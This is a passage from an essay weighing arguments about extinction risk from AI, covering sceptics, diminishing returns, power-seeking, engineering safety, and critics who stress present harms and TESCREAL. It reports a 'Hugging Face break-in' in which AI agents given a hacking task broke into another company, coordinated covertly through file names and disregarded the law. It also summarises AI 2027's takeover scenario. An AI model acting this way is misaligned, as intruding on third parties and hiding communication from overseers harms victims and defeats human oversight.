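The sceptics have a poor record of judging AI capability. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (Aaronson, 2022) describes an email discussion about GPT-3 in which Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were struck more by the model's blunders than by its abilities. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, and Alexander were more struck by its abilities.

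Marcus had found that the early models could not give the number of trophies on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would no longer fail in this way, and Pinker guessed that they still would. According to Alexander, Pinker had already expressed doubts in 2019, at the time of GPT-2. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

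LeCun made a bolder prediction in a podcast in January 2022. He said that when you push a table with an object on it, the object moves too, but he believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering the question of what happens to the object.

He also argued mathematically that errors accumulate, because a language model produces its output one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces contains no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent and 1,000 pieces, that is about 1 in 23,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the system can never correct one. Those assumptions fit agents badly, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Most of the models' 17,600 actions failed, but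 the models got in anyway because they could see what had failed and try something else.

By December 2026, AI had gone far beyond what these sceptics expected. An internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of heavy computing per problem. People who doubted in 2022 that such systems would learn to add up trophies have lost a good deal of authority on what AI will be unable to do next. Pinker has conceded that he underestimated language models, and Hofstadter changed his mind publicly in 2023.

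Mitchell's position has held up better, because she made a claim about how the systems work as well as about their scores. In 2023 she, Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard tested programs on puzzles with coloured grids, each based on a simple idea such as "inside" or "the same shape". People solved about nine in ten, and GPT-4 far fewer. When Mitchell and other colleagues returned to the puzzles in 2025, newer models matched people's accuracy in the text version. But when asked to state the rule behind an answer, the models gave one that relied on accidental features of the grid more often than people did. A system that is right for the wrong reasons may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is a good reason not to trust it with a power station. This risk gives little reason to think the system will stay weak, and people who fear misaligned AI also worry about unfamiliar conditions.

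### Knowledge that takes time to get

The second part of Pinker's argument about intelligence is that a system, however clever, can know only what observation and experiment have revealed about the world. The benchmark scores do not bear on this claim. *Enlightenment Now* argues at greater length that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that no machine could become omniscient by running faster or reading the whole internet.

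AI's recent successes in mathematics and hacking don't count against this, because a computer can check a proof in minutes without a laboratory, and an attacker learns at once whether a password works. In biology, a culture that takes three weeks to grow will take three weeks even if a hundred thousand copies of a machine are working on the problem. The copies could run many experiments side by side, but only if they had enough laboratories.

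This objection is strong against the idea that a newly made superintelligence could design a perfect weapon in an afternoon by thought alone, but much weaker against a slower scenario. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author, an AI spends years making itself useful. It cures most diseases and ends poverty before it kills anybody, in a passage that Pinker quotes. Such an AI would be able to run experiments, because people would have given it laboratories to get the cures.

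### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad has other reasons to doubt that AI will progress quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the prediction that self-improving AI will set off a runaway rise in ability. He argues that research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated, for instance, that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process with many stages can also go no faster than its slowest stage, and hardware needs energy, materials and factories. In chess, huge increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in playing strength.

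A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months, each further doubling requires *h* times as much research as the one before, and each doubling lets the AI do research *s* times as fast. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of *h*/*s* each round:

| Extra research per doubling (*h*) | Gain in research speed (*s*) | Months for successive doublings |
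|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 9, 6.75, … |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, … |
| 3 | 2 | 12, 18, 27, … |

In the top row, progress keeps accelerating, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the bottom row, progress slows down, even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

Thorstad is right that the fact that AI helps to build AI is not enough to infer an intelligence explosion, but diminishing returns don't rule one out. The research needed to double chip density grew 18-fold over some twenty doublings, or only about 15 percent per doubling. An AI whose research speed rose by more than that with each doubling would still accelerate. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks may be more important, because an AI that thinks twice as fast does not do twice the research if it spends most of its time waiting for chips or experiments.

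The extinction argument can hold without runaway growth. It requires AI to exceed human ability, which may still happen if growth slows. Slower growth would give society a better chance to learn from mistakes, because there are many more opportunities to correct AI over twenty years than over six months. Anyone who accepts Thorstad's argument should therefore lower their p(doom), but not to zero.

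Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* introduces an email discussion with Pinker that grew out of a different worry, that even if AI becomes far more intelligent than people, the extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. For example, a genius is not much better than a competent player at noughts and crosses, and nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead. The argument is plausible for some tasks and false for others, and war and politics could belong to either group.

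### Whether a clever machine would want power

The most important objection applies however capable AI becomes. Pinker and LeCun both argue that people have confused intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two occur together in humans. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that natural selection favoured ambition in our ancestors because they lived in groups where high rank brought food and mates. Other animals evolved horns for similar reasons, and intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. AI systems have not evolved under this competition, the paper argues, so they will have whatever aims their designers give them, and designers have no reason to add a drive to dominate.

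This is a good answer to films about robot uprisings, but not to Bostrom or Russell, who never supposed that AI would inherit our vices. They argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would seek it as a means. As Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the machine doesn't have to become conscious or want power for its own sake, because the argument requires "only competence aimed at a goal".

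The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* (2026) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of evading the question of whether a machine without desires can have a goal. They ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and dismiss the question as one of definition. The essay argues that whether a system really wants things affects how well we can predict it, and that much of their argument works only if it does want things. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting Stockfish, which will take an undefended queen whatever we call its motive. But Stockfish's designers fixed its goal for every position it will meet, whereas a general-purpose agent moves between writing emails, running tests and booking flights. The extinction argument needs such an agent to pursue something steadily across all of these tasks. Whether it does so is a real question, but it seems to be about consistency of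 behaviour, which researchers can observe, and not about consciousness.

In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal considers the Hugging Face break-in a clear case of harm without malice, in which the agents had a task and "didn't let a little violation of federal law get in the way". He draws on an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI gave METR only limited access. The agents had worked out how to communicate through file names. In one message, an agent told another to go ahead if it accepted its own permanent death.

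An agent that invites another to sacrifice itself shows no sign of the survival instinct that LeCun says machines lack, so he can fairly claim the case as support. Yet the group pursued its task just as stubbornly without that instinct. Self-preservation seems to have mattered to the agents only so far as it served the task, which is what Bostrom's account predicts. The incident therefore supports the sceptics' view of machine psychology, but also their opponents' view of how machines may behave. It does not show whether such behaviour would extend beyond a single task to lasting control over people.

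Pinker also argues that a machine able to turn the planet into paperclips would have to be brilliant, and that a brilliant machine would surely understand that nobody wanted this. In *Enlightenment Now* he writes that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker means. Mitchell made a similar point in The New York Times in 2019, in response to Russell's example of a machine that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and gets rid of the humans who emit it. She found it hard to believe that a superintelligence would lack common sense.

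Language models show that Pinker and Mitchell were half right. Present systems usually understand what people mean, far better than most writers on alignment expected twenty years ago. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, just as people know why they evolved a taste for sugar and still drink diet cola. OpenAI's models almost certainly knew enough to recognise that a test of hacking skill was not an invitation to steal the answers. The paperclip story is therefore a poor description of how AI is likely to fail if it has the system misread an order, but a better one if the system understands the order and pursues something else.

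Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk very seriously, holds a position between Pinker's and Yudkowsky's. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI will be deadly because its motives will be alien. He replies that a system with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, just as an employer can get honest accounts without sharing the accountant's inner life. If this is right, alignment is a narrower task than giving a machine human values, and near-certainty of failure is much harder to defend.

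### Safety as ordinary engineering

Pinker and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, expect engineers to deal with the danger as they have dealt with others. Early aircraft crashed often, and designers made flying safe by studying the crashes. Pinker finds it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. LeCun compares demanding a solution in advance to asking how to make jet engines safe before anyone has built one.

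In December 2023, Ng reported that he had given GPT-4 a function it could call to start a nuclear war, and had told it to reduce carbon emissions, of which humans are the main cause. He varied the instructions many times, but the model never called the function and instead proposed measures such as a campaign to raise awareness. The result is reassuring about crude versions of the paperclip story, but it is weak evidence about capable agents, because GPT-4 could do little on its own and the dangerous option was conspicuous.

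In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng argues that takeover scenarios are based more on science fiction than on science, and that exaggerated fear causes harm. He also suspects some companies of using that fear to burden their competitors, a claim Alexander rejects in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

The engineering argument has considerable historical support, but aircraft designers could learn from a crash because they and the other aircraft survived it. MIRI argues that nobody would be able to learn from a failure with a superintelligence in this way. Slower AI growth, as Thorstad describes, would strengthen Ng's argument because more of the failures would happen while AI was still weak enough for people to recover.

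The argument also depends on engineers being careful, and Pinker has conceded that AI companies were more reckless than he expected. IT之家 notes that many of the people driving the race come from the group that has long warned about the risk. Pinker's concession about recklessness weakens his case more than the one about language models, because he had argued that nobody would be foolish enough to deploy a powerful system without proper tests. If companies are reckless, governments have to impose safety engineering, and his confidence has to rest on their ability to do it. Moderate defenders of the extinction argument hold roughly the same position, though Pinker has dangers short of extinction in mind.

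### From hostile AI to the death of everyone

Marcus has often warned that AI companies are irresponsible, but he doubts that an AI that turned against humanity could kill everyone. People live on every continent and on remote islands, their genetic diversity makes it unlikely that any disease would kill them all, and some of them are very resourceful. He thinks catastrophes well short of extinction are much more likely.

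*AI 2027* describes a complete path to extinction. The AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. The scenario breaks no law of nature, but it gets around objections like Marcus's by giving the AI another ability each time, and it ends up depending on a robot industry that can run without people.

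Pinker argued in his essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019) that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine and appeal to our psychological biases. Psychologists have shown that people often find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though added detail can only make it less likely. For example, a scenario that requires five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of happening, has about a 17 percent chance overall.

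Defenders answer that there are many paths to extinction. With five separate paths of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 60 percent. However, this assumes the paths are independent, and they aren't. Most of them require the same failures, such as an AI with harmful aims that nobody detects, so a world that avoids one path will probably avoid several. Neither the number of extinction scenarios people can describe nor the implausibility of any one of them is therefore a good guide to the probability of extinction.

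Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the extinction argument to see how much more plausible it becomes. AI might produce vaccines against engineered viruses or help to deflect an asteroid. These benefits are real, and a ban would delay them, but they do not simply cancel the danger. Natural threats such as asteroids have a very low probability in any one century, as the record of human survival shows. Defending against a virus can also be harder than making one, because the vaccine has to reach billions of people while the virus spreads by itself.

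Marcus's objection is strong against extinction in the strict sense but weaker against existential catastrophes that people would survive, such as a permanent loss of control. An AI that controlled the world's armies and food supply would not have to find everyone hiding in a bunker. Kaplan and Persuasion would presumably call this just as fanciful, but they would have to rely on the argument about motives, because the points about geography and genetic diversity would no longer apply.

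### What still divides Pinker and Alexander

Pinker's long rejoinder of 23 November begins with the extermination scene from *AI 2027*. He remarks that the forecast's most likely year is about six weeks away, though he adds that its authors' median dates were somewhat later. The jibe is not quite fair, because the scene takes place in 2030, and 2027 is the year of the decisive AI advances that lead up to it. His criticism of Alexander's own odds, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, is stronger. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice.

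Alexander's case from successive GPT models supports the claim that AI will exceed human ability. A one-in-four chance of extinction also depends on AI having dangerous aims and people failing to stop it, and no benchmark measures either. Pinker has given up the forecasts that made his confidence look well founded. He can still say that intelligence is a mechanism and doesn't bring ambition with it, but neither claim establishes how large the danger from competent, badly supervised agents will be. He was still arguing the point about ambition four days later, when Shermer (2026) interviewed him in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* on whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

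They also disagree about how talk of extinction affects people. Pinker has argued since 2018 that we should treat genuine threats as problems to solve and not as "apocalypses-in-waiting", because people who expect the end may stop trying to prevent it. In *Enlightenment Now* he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and that they had to look after themselves and those they loved. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* calls his phrase for such warnings, the "drumbeat of doom", misleading.

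The survey is weak evidence, since gloomy people may both expect disaster and keep to their families without one causing the other. In 2026, fear of extinction led AI researchers to resign, sign letters and lobby governments, which also counts against Pinker's view that such fear leads to fatalism. But these researchers had unusual influence over the outcome, and members of the public without it might react more as Pinker expects.

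The dispute is heated, but Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want regulation, and that neither wants a ban. In practice, they differ mainly on pace, since Alexander also wants a slowdown.

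## Critics who put present harms and corporate power first

Pinker and Alexander both think the chance of extinction is worth arguing about, but Gebru, Bender and several other critics doubt it. These critics think the debate itself does harm, because it occupies legislators and journalists while companies are already using AI to watch, sort and underpay people. Most of them also think the extinction argument is wrong, but they put far less effort into refuting it than Pinker does.

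### What the critics hold

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. She thought the story was pulling regulation away from the problems it needs to solve. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, objected in 2024 that the subject "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2023 Scientific American article by the sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, for the view that extinction talk diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies.

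Bender (2026) also objects to the term "artificial intelligence". She argues that people keep stretching it to cover different things, which makes separate tools for folding proteins, playing chess and translating seem like one flexible mind. If she is right, a forecast of what "AI" will do has no clear subject. Her point works well for chess programs and protein models, but less well for a language model that translates, writes software and solves open problems in mathematics.

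Gebru and Torres make a similar objection to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the system that OpenAI and its rivals say they want to build. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* compares four definitions of AGI by its builders, and they describe four different machines. Engineers test a product against its intended job, and Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test a system meant to do everything. The abstract of their paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, gives this as the main reason to doubt that a "safe AGI" is possible. MIRI also doubts that tests could show such a system to be safe, but it wants to halt development, while Gebru and Torres want engineers to build narrower systems with a defined purpose.

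They also want people to look at who the attempt harms. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. A start-up that translates Ethiopian languages lost investors who believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although both companies' models perform poorly in those languages.

These critics often make three independent claims together, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that extinction warnings take attention and money from present harms, which depends on what legislators, journalists and funders do. The second is that the warnings help AI companies by making their products look powerful and by directing regulators' attention to systems that do not exist yet. The third is that the warnings come from an ideology with a troubling past.

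### How a warning could crowd out other harms

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the clearest account of how concern about extinction could distract from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. The four accept that some work on extinction is worthwhile. They object to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and compare it to the risk from asteroids, a real danger on which societies have sensibly chosen to spend little. One of the four is a vice president at Google, so this criticism does not come only from the companies' opponents.

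These critics' most useful point is that a rule made for one danger can make another worse. A ban on publishing powerful models openly might keep a rogue system off the internet, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect the models and for small firms to compete with large ones. More money or longer sittings would not remove this conflict.

Some defenders do rank existential risk above present harms, as the critics say. When asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues cease to matter. Hinton has called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias, but he added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

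Häggström points out that extra attention to one subject can also help related ones. Extinction warnings might persuade people that AI's effects on society matter in general, which would bring some new attention to present harms. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms. If the warnings raise the total to 150 hours and cut the share for present harms to 60 percent, present harms get 90 hours, so a critic who measures shares and a defender who measures hours would both be right. If the total rises only to 120 hours with the same 60 percent share, present harms get 72 hours, fewer than before. Present harms gain time when the total grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks.

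### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions, all on the same subject, which was either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

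The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms. The last column gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted this probability upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and a few would have looked significant by chance.

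| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only clearly reliable change is an increase. Only one result suggests distraction, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, and it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third study did not replicate it. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of that size unlikely. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because participants in the second study judged one randomly chosen present harm, while those in the third judged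 all of them. Häggström also cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support work on present harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a limited amount of worry. But it doesn't show how legislators divide their time or funders their money. Participants could raise all their ratings at once, whereas a committee with ten days for hearings on AI has to take a day from one subject to give it to another. The participants also read five headlines once, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Whittaker is worried about what regulators do, and a regulator can be alert to a problem but have nobody free to work on it.

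### Laws, searches and grants

Häggström cites another early test, in which Grunewald examined how attention and resources for AI ethics changed in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Grunewald drew on policy, Google searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. Häggström thinks this evidence points quite clearly to a substantial net gain for AI ethics, though too much else was happening to prove what caused it.

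American policy offers little evidence for the critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction would divert resources, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said this was because national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

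The search data are mixed. From January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright, but a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 in searches for Bender. Most other estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The calculation controls only for general interest in AI, so a lawsuit or a new book could have distorted the results. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time extinction was in the news, possibly because journalists wanted a dissenting view.

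Money would matter more than followers, and the critics' own organisations did well at raising it. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations often settle their grants many months ahead, so they may have decided on some of this money before the warnings.

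The parallel with environmentalism is the weakest of the five. Deaths from air pollution fell in rich countries while climate change was coming to dominate the environmental agenda, so concern about the larger and more distant danger did not obviously displace concern about the nearer one. But those countries had made much of their progress on air pollution before they took up climate change, and poor countries have had to face both at once.

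This evidence shows that support for work on present harms did not collapse in 2023. But the warnings may still have slowed its growth, since ChatGPT was raising interest in everything connected with AI and could have hidden such an effect.

European politics offers the critics a better example. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that seconds later she praised American AI companies' voluntary rules, which they had designed themselves, and that some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He adds that a 2021 Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. The warnings did reach the top of European politics, but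 it is unclear whether they weakened the Act, since France and Germany had their own AI companies to protect. The final Act still regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing.

Researchers could get better data by sorting hearings, bills and regulators' staff hours by the kind of harm they deal with, and comparing legislatures where extinction became a major topic with similar ones where it didn't. For research money, they would need to know whether funders who took up existential risk cut their other AI grants or brought in new money. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a useful case because its timing had nothing to do with any legislature's calendar. If committees dropped planned work on discrimination or fraud to discuss extinction after the resignation, the critics would have the evidence they now lack.

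### Whether the warnings serve the companies

The argument that extinction warnings are good for business spread widely after Coxon resigned. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who say their products could end humanity are in effect saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that there is little difference between enthusiasts and people who warn about AI, since both say the technology is immensely powerful. It also quotes Bender's complaint about whom journalists treat as experts.

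Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI executives to tobacco executives. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more evidence on smoking rather than deny the evidence against it. "More research is needed" became their answer to every proposed rule. He argues that AI executives have found a better method, which is to exaggerate a future danger so that the present ones look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. He compares this to Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, an imaginary high-speed capsule, which he says was meant to stop a real railway project in California.

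Kayser-Bril's comparison of AI companies with tobacco companies is weakest on who started the warnings about AI risk. He credits the Statement on AI Risk to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety published it and the executives only signed. MIRI and Bostrom had been issuing such warnings since before either company existed. Tobacco companies also knew more than they admitted in public, whereas the AI researchers who have spoken out say they are as frightened in private as in public. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and used it than that they planned it in a secret meeting. His claim that technology companies still respond to harms that have already happened as tobacco companies did is better supported. In a trial in March 2026 over whether their products are addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that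 the evidence was too weak to blame the companies.

Marcus makes a version of the charge that does not assume bad faith. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he defends Coxon against people who were smearing him and accepts that staff at these companies believe what they say. But he argues that a decade of sincere warnings has made the companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time somebody predicts the end of the world. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he extends this to governments, arguing that officials who heard that language models would decide the fate of nations wanted to own them. When Amodei refused to let the American military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI. Marcus thinks the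 warnings helped make Hegseth so aggressive.

It is hard to tell from the timing whether he is right about investors. Impressive new models attract money and frighten people, so investment and warnings would rise together even if neither affected the other. The pause letter, for example, came out a week after GPT-4. A fairer test would look at how AI companies' valuations changed after warnings that didn't coincide with a new product.

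Funding from people worried about extinction is more direct evidence that they strengthened the companies. By Globaia's account, Tallinn was an early backer of DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud. These funders hoped that careful developers would build powerful AI first. If Marcus is right that the race is the danger, their money made it worse, whatever investors thought of their warnings.

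The claim about regulation is easier to check. If warnings served the companies by steering the law towards the distant future, the companies should welcome laws based on them. California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 and the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, was such a bill. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list its main parts as an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for developers. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only catastrophes, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

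SB 1047, which some existential-risk organisations supported, is strong evidence against the idea that these organisations serve the industry's political interests. The bill would have made the largest companies, and hardly anyone else, liable for disasters caused by their models. The industry's support for Leading the Future, the super PAC that backs candidates who favour light regulation, is further evidence. A company that regarded fear of extinction as free advertising would have less reason to spend millions on keeping politicians who share that fear out of office.

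A narrower version of the charge is still plausible. Companies may like extinction warnings as long as nothing binding follows from them. Signing a 22-word statement commits a chief executive to nothing and makes the product sound formidable, and a voluntary pledge commits the company to little more. Executives at OpenAI and Google signed the statement and their companies fought the bill, as this account predicts, but Anthropic fits it less well.

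The bill also gives some support to the complaint about distraction. Critics cited by Bareis and colleagues argue that such proposals shifted American debate from immediate threats to speculative ones. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. A model far below the $100 million threshold can still be used to deny someone a job or a loan.

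Companies can also gain from the language people use to discuss accidents. Jaiswal (2025), summarising Gebru and Torres's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains their view that describing AI as a kind of person lets its makers escape blame. For example, one can describe the Hugging Face break-in as AI agents escaping and robbing another company, or as OpenAI removing its models' safeguards, giving them a hacking task and running them on a network with an unknown security hole. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second makes clear who should compensate Hugging Face.

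Journalists have been wary of taking this criticism too far. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* observes that left-leaning critics reflexively dismissed the September warnings as more industry talk, and calls this response too easy. The warnings may well serve the companies' interests, but that does not affect whether the warnings are true.

### The TESCREAL thesis

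The critics' third claim is that the fear of extinction came from seven movements, which Gebru and Torres grouped under the acronym TESCREAL in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They argue that these movements explain why companies want AGI, and why the same people describe it as both paradise and doom.

| Movement | Central idea | People and groups Gebru and Torres connect with it |
|---|---|---|
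| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can expand without limit, helped by free markets | Max More, the Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon outrun human understanding and break history in two | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
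| Cosmism | Posthumans and conscious machines should spread through the universe and rebuild it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Yudkowsky, Alexander, the website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should calculate how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Open Philanthropy |
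| Longtermism | The far future matters so much that it should shape what people do now | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

The rationalism in the acronym is an internet community that has little to do with Descartes's philosophy. Longtermism relies on ideas from the other movements in the acronym to estimate how many people could live in the future. For example, Bostrom's estimate that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ people counts digital people.

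Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics, the programme of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Huxley, who helped to popularise the term "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Today's transhumanists reply that they favour individual choice and reject the old movement's coercion and racism. Gebru and Torres doubt this. They cite messages from the 1990s in which leading figures on an Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. They also cite support within the movements for Charles Murray, whom they regard as a scientific racist. Cremer, Kemp's co-author, has described an internal scoring system in effective altruism that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that racism, sexism and other prejudices remain widespread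 in the movement to build AGI, and that this produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders see what people on opposing sides of the AI debate have in common. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen says that anyone who slows it down will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres then treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but do not want to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. The objection applies more to Torres's journalism than to the TESCREAL paper, which concedes that many people working on AGI do not share these views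 or have never heard of them.

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, so a longtermist who thought AI was harmless would care about the climate more than most people do. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to kill everyone, and to do so soon. Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is valid but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public, partly because it may make the danger sound remote.

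An idea's ancestry is a poor guide to whether it is true. Galton also developed statistical correlation, which researchers now use to look for racial bias in algorithms. The claim that a capable system will tend to resist shutdown is no stronger or weaker because people with ugly opinions have passed it on. Ancestry matters more when an idea involves value judgements. If a small and unusual group decides which future counts as humanity's "potential", or whose values an AI should learn, its attitude to ordinary people is relevant, and Cremer's scoring system deserves an explanation.

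Torres also predicts that people who now call for a slowdown will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think somebody has solved alignment. Häggström admits that he first found this absurd but now sees some signs of it, such as company heads who sign warnings and race ahead anyway. Bostrom's recent paper against long delay is another sign. Häggström's disgust at that paper is evidence for Brennan's view, because it shows two prominent people from the same supposed creed disagreeing on the most important practical question.

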